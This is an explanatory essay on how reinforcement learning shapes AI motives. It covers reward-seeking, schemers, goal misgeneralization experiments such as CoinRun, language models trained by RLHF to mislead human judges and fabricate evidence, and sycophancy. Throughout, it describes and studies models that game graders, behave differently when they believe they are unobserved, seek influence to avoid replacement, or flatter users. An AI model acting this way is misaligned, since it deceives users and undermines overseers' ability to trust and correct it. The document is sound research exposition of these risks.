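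Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but he noted in November 2022 that this is not true in general. The essay now describes training as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He still thinks that a network changes most easily in ways that draw on the concepts it already uses.

A code reviewer that learned in this piecemeal way might pick up habits of looking for unchecked inputs, distrusting code without comments, and giving way when the user insists. Together, these habits could match the engineer's verdict on nearly every training example. The reviewer would have neither a general rule of reporting what it takes to be true nor a model of what the engineer thinks. Its verdict on the lost payment would depend on which habits the routine happened to trigger.

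This argument doesn't show that models will be honest. Turner thinks an agent is unlikely to reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A model could seek the engineer's approval, or try to make the tests pass, without having that preference. Approval correlates with reward as closely as anything does, so his reply to the objection about selection implies that training also selects for seeking approval.

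Turner also conceded two points that matter for language models. First, if an agent trains on many kinds of task, training may reinforce thoughts about reward on all of them, but a task-specific skill only on its own task. Second, he had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining text discusses rewards and graders, so it may already produce some reasoning about them that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this last point and now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

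Mallen and Shlegeris develop the point about varied tasks in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat training as selection among patterns of computation, in which a pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that earns reward. A well-chosen set of habits could earn as much reward as single-mindedly pursuing it. But whenever training introduces an unfamiliar task, the model has no habit for it. If the model can still tell which actions would be rewarded, acting on that knowledge earns reward, and training strengthens the general tendency to do so. They compare this with how language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising each text. They add that habits could survive if developers use only a handful of different reward functions, since the model would then need only one motive for each.

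Mallen and Shlegeris accept that flawed rewards count against the motives developers intend, but they don't think this rules those motives out. Real training stops well short of the highest possible reward, and many current models probably finish it without trying some of the tricks that would have increased their reward. Training can't strengthen a trick that the model never tries. Intended motives may also have a head start, because pretraining and developers' descriptions of how the model should behave make them salient. If these motives still earn less reward, a few bad habits could make up the difference while the intended motives keep most of their influence.

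### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

A toy model from 2026 puts numbers on the contest between local habits and reward-seeking. In some of its attempts at a task, a model reasons about how to get reward, and in the others it doesn't. Let p be the probability that it does, S its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it doesn't. L measures local skill, meaning methods that work in one training environment and may be useless elsewhere. The expected reward is

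$$R = pS + (1 - p)L$$

Suppose p is 0.01, S is 0.6 and L is 0.4, so R is 0.402. Reasoning about reward works better here, so training increases p, and each extra percentage point adds 0.002 to the expected reward. But training also improves the skills. Raising L by 0.1 would add 0.099 to the expected reward, while raising S by 0.1 would add only 0.001, because the model so rarely reasons about reward. Local skill is therefore likely to improve much faster. If L catches up with S while p is still small, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage and p stops rising.

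Training in more environments can change the result. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts in each environment, which give it 10 attempts' worth of practice at reward-seeking and 990 at local methods. If reward-seeking skills transfer completely between environments and local skills don't transfer at all, then with 100 environments the model can draw on 1,000 attempts' worth of practice at reward-seeking in each one, but still only 990 at the local methods. For example, the habit of asking what the grader will check helps with both formatting spreadsheets and debugging a web page, while a formatting trick helps only with spreadsheets. Successes in all 100 environments also reinforce the tendency to reason about reward, so p rises faster.

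The toy model therefore has a critical number of environments, above which reward-seeking wins. The less often the model reasons about reward at the start, the higher this number is. If p began at 0.001, for instance, the critical number would be about 1,000. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and in how much they had in common, as long as reward-seeking began with an advantage in skill on average and transferred no worse than local skills did.

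The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic:

- Getting better at local methods does not help the model when it reasons about reward, or the reverse.
- The effects of training in different environments simply add up.
- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or is not.
- A single number describes how inclined the model is to seek reward.

Relaxing the first of these assumptions could strengthen the conclusion. A model that has worked out what the grader wants still has to write the code, so practice at writing code should raise S as well as L. The author expects reward-seeking to win more easily in that case. The toy model also omits any penalty for the extra reasoning. Developers who penalise long answers would favour quick habits.

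A larger limitation is that the equation isn't specific to reward. If p is instead the probability that the model tries to work out the true answer and report it, the same calculation shows that varied training favours honesty over local habits, provided that honesty transfers well and starts with an advantage. The author agrees that many of the abstract reasoning skills developers want would also carry over between environments. Variety thus favours general policies over local ones, but which general policy the model learns depends largely on whether the graders make predictable errors. If they don't, an honest model at least doesn't have to reason about the grader.

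Nobody has measured these quantities in the training of a leading model. A proposed first test would use small language models, in which experimenters could set the initial skills and the amount of transfer, then check whether training follows the equations.

### Kinds of reward-seeker

A model that seeks reward could be after several different things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three that would be hard to tell apart in training. The most familiar is the reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share one reward, such as all the steps of a coding task. A model might instead seek the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

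$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. If they don't discount it, the return on every action equals the reward for the episode, and both aims lead to the same behaviour. If rewards arrive at several points and later ones count for less, a model that aims only to maximize the return on its current action may take a small gain now and miss a larger one later in the same task.

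A third possibility is that the model learns to pursue influence in deployment, when people use it for real work. It would then seek reward only as far as reward helped it remain the version in use.

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to expose some of these models. Developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless in a sealed environment. A model that seeks reward for the episode should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. A model that seeks influence should refuse to avoid losing its place, and an honest and helpful model should refuse too. Accepting is therefore evidence of a problem, but a model that refuses may still have one. The model may also not believe the offer. If a model accepts and the developers train it not to, it may learn to distrust such offers or to seek influence instead.

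How these models behave after training depends largely on how they treat the possibility that someone is still grading them. Some might always act as if they were in training, whatever the evidence, and keep saying what a grader would accept. Others might do so only to the extent that grading seemed likely, and act on their other motives, good or bad, once they were confident that nobody was grading.

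### Counting possible goals

A schemer is a model that seeks reward or influence only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Joe Carlsmith has examined an argument that training is likely to produce schemers because so many kinds of schemer are possible. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well in training, whereas a model can want reward for its own sake in only a few ways. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as a reason to expect scheming. The same reasoning suggests that training may not produce an honest model, since only a few of the goals that lead to honest-looking answers involve honesty.

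Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that, by the same kind of counting, neural networks should not be able to generalise at all. Suppose a network trained on pictures labelled "cat" or "not cat" has to label ten new ones. The new pictures can be labelled in 1,024 ways, and only one is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Real networks do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

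A more cautious form of the argument survives this objection. It holds only that one should take the large number of bad goals seriously if nobody knows which goals training favours. But even this form depends on how goals are counted. "Make as many paperclips as possible" and "make as many blue paperclips as possible" could count as two goals or as variants of one. Redwood Research also argues that training might not favour schemers, because a schemer has to keep track of the fact that reward is only a means to its goal. If this extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may gradually disappear and leave a model that simply seeks reward or influence. Without some measure of how strongly training favours each kind of goal, counting goals is little help in predicting what a model will learn.

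### What each view predicts

To tell these views apart, a test has to change something that training held constant. Suppose the code reviewer looks at the payment routine with the hidden bug and can recognise the bug. The table compares three versions of the reviewer, including a reward-seeker that wants reward for the current episode and believes what the developers tell it.

| What the developers tell the reviewer | Honest policy | Reward-seeker | Local habits |
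|---|---|---|---|
| The usual engineer will grade the verdict | buggy | correct | depends on how the code looks |
| An expert who would find the bug will grade it | buggy | buggy | probably the same as before |
| It will earn full reward for giving no verdict | buggy | no verdict | probably the same as before |

The views also differ about what should happen as training changes. If models that can predict their graders tend to exploit them, dishonesty should appear first on questions where graders' errors are most predictable, and it should increase as models get better at predicting people. If what a model learns from rewards depends mostly on its pretraining, two models with different pretraining could learn different lessons from identical rewards. If a model is made of local habits, its honesty should vary by topic. It might be frank about code and evasive about medicine, and no single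 statement about who is grading should change its answers everywhere at once. In the toy model, adding environments while keeping the number of attempts in each the same should eventually make reasoning about reward dominate, if that reasoning starts with an advantage and transfers better than local skills.

Cotra and the reader who objected to her essay also discussed how to test whether a model keeps what it learns early in training. She suggested training a model to pursue red things and then rewarding it for pursuing blue ones. If it kept pursuing red things, she would find it more plausible that a model could stay honest even where deception earned more reward. The reader thought it would be more realistic to keep the tasks the same throughout and have direct pursuit of reward earn more than the safe goal only in rare cases, so that a model might learn the safe goal first and switch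 later.

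## What do game-playing agents learn when two goals earn the same reward?

It is hard to tell whether a language model answered honestly, because nobody can reliably check what it believes. Games avoid this problem. Experimenters write the reward themselves and know it is correct, so they can move an object that stayed in one place during training and see where the agent goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

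The standard experiment dates from 2021 and uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Going right and going for the coin therefore earned the same reward. When the experimenters put the coin in random places in new levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

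In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking coins, because a simple program that only ever moved right, with or without a jump, collected the coin in 55.50%. Many coins lie along the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

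The coin may still have influenced the agents slightly. Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

Heading for the end wall would have earned the agent the same reward in training as going right. To find out which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and which training uses to judge the agent's moves. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Two parts of one network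 had learned different proxies from the same rewards, so a developer who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### How much variety breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent much less likely to miss a moved coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues, who used a different network and training algorithm, instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of every level. This limited variety was enough for their agents to find coins anywhere, including in the left 80% of a level, where no coin had appeared in training.

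Other games needed more variety in training than CoinRun. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The experimenters then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a larger region around the corner, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer could not have known in advance that the maze would need more variety.

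An agent can also learn to pursue a proxy that earns no reward itself. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

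Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where apples earn a reward and shields only protect the agent from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had practised without monsters.

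The closest parallel to a grader-simulating policy is an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, so following the partner earned the same reward as visiting the spheres correctly. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it lost points for each wrong sphere and received its past rewards as an input.

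Researchers came across the spheres case in an agent built for another purpose, but they designed most of the other games to produce the failure. These results therefore show that correct rewards can teach the wrong goal, but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

### 276 choices that training left open

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how to predict which goal an agent will learn, using 108 agents in small mazes. Each training maze contained a single object, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 possible goals.

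Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects as a second goal, which produced another 96 agents. They left out blue second goals because red and blue are interchangeable for this network.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes per pair and recorded how often it reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The agents had never been trained to choose between two objects. If an agent trained on a red cross has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, neither choice is wrong. The experiment shows how agents extend a goal to cases the reward did not cover.

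To test whether the agents chose consistently, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. They assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, as in the formula for reward models. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences, even though training had not rewarded consistency.

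Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a red cross, an agent strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes. But after training on a red diamond, it preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had also found a preference for colour in an agent trained on a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Shape therefore matters more only on average, and the result depends on the particular shape and colour. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of the colours.

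Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal affected what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

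### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how reward would change those numbers.

It first describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape, with ones for the two features the object has. A second list, w, contains the ten latent variables, which represent what the agent has learned so far. The value of an object to the agent is

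$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where S is a ten-by-ten table of numbers called the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly each feature gains value in training and how much of that value spills over to other features. For instance, the fitted matrix implies that training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive.

The values then give the predicted choices. If a maze contains objects a and b, the probability that the agent reaches a first is

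$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. In a training maze with only the goal, the probability of reaching it is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). To simulate training, the method changes w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. With both terms, w stops changing when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from the w that the first goal produced.

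Brown and Young fitted the matrix S, the number τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, so that the simulated choices matched the observed ones as closely as possible. They used the same 57 numbers for every agent, so the predictions differ between agents only because their training histories differ.

A simplified example shows why early goals persist. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, nothing spills over, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal is worth 2. The features then end up with these values:

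| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, red and diamond are worth 1 each. The red cross therefore starts the second stage worth 1 because it is red, and red and cross split the remaining 1 equally, which leaves cross worth 0.5. The second stage doesn't lower the value of diamond, which stays at 1. Given a choice between a black diamond and a black cross, the agent will go to the diamond more often, although its most recent rewards were for a cross.

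If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started from 0, and all four features would have ended at 1 in either order. Brown and Young likewise observed that the order of the goals made a large difference only when they had a feature in common. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

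Brown and Young tested the method on training histories they had not used to fit it. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where 0 would be a perfect match.

| Method | A quarter of histories held out | Fitted to one goal, tested on two | Fitted without worthless objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
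| Same, but ignoring the order of goals | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column is the hardest test, because the method had to predict the effect of a second goal using only data from agents trained on one. Its predictions had roughly half the mismatch of a blind guess. They became much worse when the first goal was ignored, so early training clearly mattered. Ignoring the order of the goals made them only slightly worse, so order explains a small part of the differences between agents.

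Some of the remaining mismatch comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Under this assumption, even values fitted directly to each agent's own choices leave a mismatch of 0.125 on the full data. Latent policy gradients do well within that limit, with a mismatch of 0.151. But Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one algorithm, and they note that much longer training might weaken the influence of early goals and easily learned features.

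### Was CoinRun solved?

In a paper subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong and colleagues claim to have corrected the agent's wrong goal in CoinRun without giving it any reward information from the changed levels. In their method, Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), the agent first explores 50 levels with moved coins and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these with training images, which are labelled by whether they led to reward, and produces two possible targets of the reward. In CoinRun, one was the coin and the other was the right-hand end of the level.

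A person then looked at one typical image for each guess and picked the right guess. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen guess as its reward. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A version that pursued both guesses equally, without a person choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the first result as a more than fourfold improvement. They measure from the 55.50% of coins collected by the program that always moves right, which the ordinary agent beats by 3.63 percentage points and the ACE agent by 16.20. The ACE agent sometimes turns back for a coin where the ordinary agent stays stuck at the wall, so its goal does seem to have changed. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on moved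 coins with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of these misses are due to the wrong goal and how many to the agent dying on the way. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

The method needed access to the new levels, further training in them and, for the best result, a person who could recognise the right goal, though it did not use the game's reward there. Recognising the right goal is easy when the choice is between a picture of a coin and a picture of a wall. For the code reviewer, the two guesses would be "report the bug" and "agree with the engineer", and if the engineer had to choose by looking at the two verdicts on the payment routine, he would pick the wrong one.

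### Searching for the levels that matter

Training could also concentrate on the levels where the proxy fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to do this without knowing the proxy in advance. The method uses regret, the difference between the highest expected reward any agent could achieve in a level and the expected reward of the agent being trained.

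Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes and earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 990 of them and somewhere else in the other 10. A mouse that always runs to the corner and never meets the cheese elsewhere earns 0.99 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the maximum, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that fully pursues the proxy can meet the stopping condition if the share of levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce such an agent.

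Suppose a second program chooses the mazes to maximise the mouse's regret. It will choose only from the 10 exceptions, where the mouse earns 0 and could have earned 1. The mouse's regret is then 1, far above the tolerated 0.01, so training has to continue until the mouse goes for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within the tolerance also comes within that tolerance of the best possible reward in any mixture of these levels, assuming it can see everything relevant about the level. The second program has to maximise regret because, if it only minimised reward, it could choose mazes where the cheese can't be reached, and the mouse would learn nothing from them.

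In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments in simple grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the proxy. Regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they still failed in some cases.

The proof also requires the reward to be correct in the exceptional levels, and the analogy with honesty fails there. If the engineer's verdicts supply the reward, the honest reviewer is the one with a regret of 1 on the payment routine. A program that searched for high regret would find exactly the bugs that the engineer misses and train the honest reviewer to stop reporting them. The method could help with planted bugs by finding the ones that a reviewer is most likely to get wrong.

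### From mazes to language models

The particular features these agents learned are weak evidence about what language models learn. The agents used a kind of image network that tends to favour shape, and they started from random weights, so they had no concept of a coin before training. A language model already has many human concepts from pretraining, so different factors may determine whether it learns honesty or apparent honesty when both earn the same reward.

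But having the right concept is not always enough. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from 2021, ten examples of a dialogue in which it asks for the values of unknown quantities and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, but when the expression was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It had been instructed to give the answer once it knew all the values, but always asking at least one question fitted the examples just as well. Gopher learned this from the prompt, without any reinforcement learning, and it was much weaker than current models, so the case shows only that a pretrained model can also extend a pattern in the wrong way.

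Language models can also have goals that these agents could not. The CoinRun agent had no information about the experimenters or how they calculated its reward, so it could not have learned to please a grader. The agent that visited spheres did receive its past rewards as an input, but it still followed its partner while losing points. This behavior fits Alex Turner's picture of local habits better than reward-seeking. But the agent had trained on only one kind of task, and the toy model of varied training also predicts habits rather than reward-seeking when there are few environments.

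The finding about early goals may be more relevant to language models, since developers train them in several stages. Suppose they first reward a model for answers that users like, and then for honest answers to questions where users like the honest answer. If the model learned as the maze agents did, with liking corresponding to red and honesty to the cross, the second stage would reinforce honesty less than it would have without the first. The model might still favour popular answers when the two goals conflict. Brown and Young have shown this effect only for colours and shapes. Experimenters could test for it in language models by training two copies of a model on the same two stages in opposite orders, then asking both copies questions to which the honest answer is unwelcome.

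## What is learned when the grader can be fooled?

In the coin and cheese experiments the reward was correct, so the intended goal and a proxy could earn the same reward during training. When people or reward models grade a language model, their mistakes often make the proxy earn more during training, as when a convincing wrong answer scores higher than an honest one. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable errors covers only perfectly trained agents, so finding out how much of the proxy a real model learns requires experiments.

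### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people. They trained two language models with about seven billion weights each. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the experimenters could check whether what people believed was true.

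For the reading task, the experimenters tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments on this same task and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. People in a pilot checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the experimenters imitated this checking by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest of each problem's roughly 34 tests.

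They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
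|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The increases in the last column, which the abstract gives as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, the judges accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often than before in both cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in how often the model was right don't affect it. Correctness barely changed, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. After the model was trained on the first reward, readers did worse than chance at judging its answers.

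Training made the models better at defending errors. The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges found the logic harder to follow and relied on tests. One wrong program passed all four tests a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

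As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with rewards based on the true answers. Correctness rose, and the judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of flaws in the reward, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A grader that never saw the passage

Other researchers later examined the published code and disputed that the reading experiment used a standard set-up. They found that both reward models graded answers without the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that average about 5,000. GPT-4o, another language model, rated more than 86% of these openings as having too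 little information to settle the question. When the researchers ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell. They then gave both the model and the grader the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about half to above 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. The critics did not repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment.

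The original team replied that they had withheld the passage from the grader on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that many developers with limited computing power also cut their inputs. The first point reasonably describes some graders, but the readers in the human study had the passage, so the model had trained against a weaker grader than the people it was later tested on.

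The human measurements are still valid, since the judges did accept more wrong answers after training. The reading results are much weaker evidence about what a model learns when it could have answered correctly. A model that has seen a tenth of the passage can seldom find the correct answer, and a grader that has seen none of it can't reward the model for doing so, which left the model little to learn except persuasion. In the rerun, the model could find correct answers and the grader could recognise them, and the model learned to give them.

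The programming result is now the stronger of the two. About a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming grader's weakness is also realistic, because people who review code often run a few simple cases and stop.

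### Does human feedback reward agreement?

A model can also win approval by telling people what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often gave up correct answers, and one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five are long obsolete, but the study's analysis of where the behaviour comes from is still useful.

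Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and had a language model describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They fitted a statistical model to predict which response people preferred from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors even when the other features were equal, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred truthful responses. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

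Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mixed reward like this can still push a model towards agreement. They analyse an idealised form of training that balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its end point is a policy that gives response y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

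where π_base is the starting policy, r is the reward, and β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If agreement earns 1 more than correction, the trained model agrees 40% of the time when β is 1, and 65% when β is 2. If correction earns 1 more, agreement falls to 8% when β is 1. A model that starts out almost certain of the facts hardly moves. If it agreed only once in 1,000 times, a β of 2 would raise this to about seven times in 1,000.

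Strong optimisation can even increase a behaviour that weak optimisation reduces. Suppose every correction earns 1, while agreement earns 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time, when it is especially charming. Correction earns more on average. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, gentle training with a β of 0.1 lowers agreement slightly, to 49%. Training with a β of 1 raises it to 85%, because the exponential gives far more weight to the rare charming responses. A developer who had compared only average rewards, or tested only a lightly trained model, would have expected agreement to fall.

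Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so it confirms what the reward favours but not what a model would learn from it. Shapira and colleagues also report that a model trained by reinforcement on such a reward was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

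The raters' preference for agreement may be less general than these results suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often the right response, since many users are right. For three collections of human comparisons, they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The table gives the probability that raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the probability that they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

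| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that people generally prefer flattery. But a weak average preference is compatible with strong sycophancy on particular prompts, because optimisation acts on each prompt separately. Real users in Chatbot Arena only slightly favoured agreeable responses on average, but strongly favoured them when someone was in the wrong in a moral or personal matter. Users probably want to hear that they are right about a personal dispute more than about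 a scientific fact.

### When users grade their own conversations

Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason raters might reward agreement. A rater who shares the user's mistake will honestly judge the agreeing response better. This should happen most when the same person writes the prompt and grades the response, so they conjecture that such feedback makes models more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters. The large preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, because users there vote on answers to their own prompts. However, the three collections also differ in their instructions, topics and the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

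A model would have to learn to detect what the user wants to hear in order to please a rater who likes to be flattered, but to predict what the user believes in order to please a rater who is mistaken. A developer who looks only at the votes can't tell the two kinds of rater apart.

Companies that train on signals from their own users run the same risk. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts, including one from OpenAI in 2025, that attribute lapses in a deployed model's behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals. Such accounts offer evidence from inside a real product, which no laboratory study can, but they lack a control, and several things usually change between product versions.

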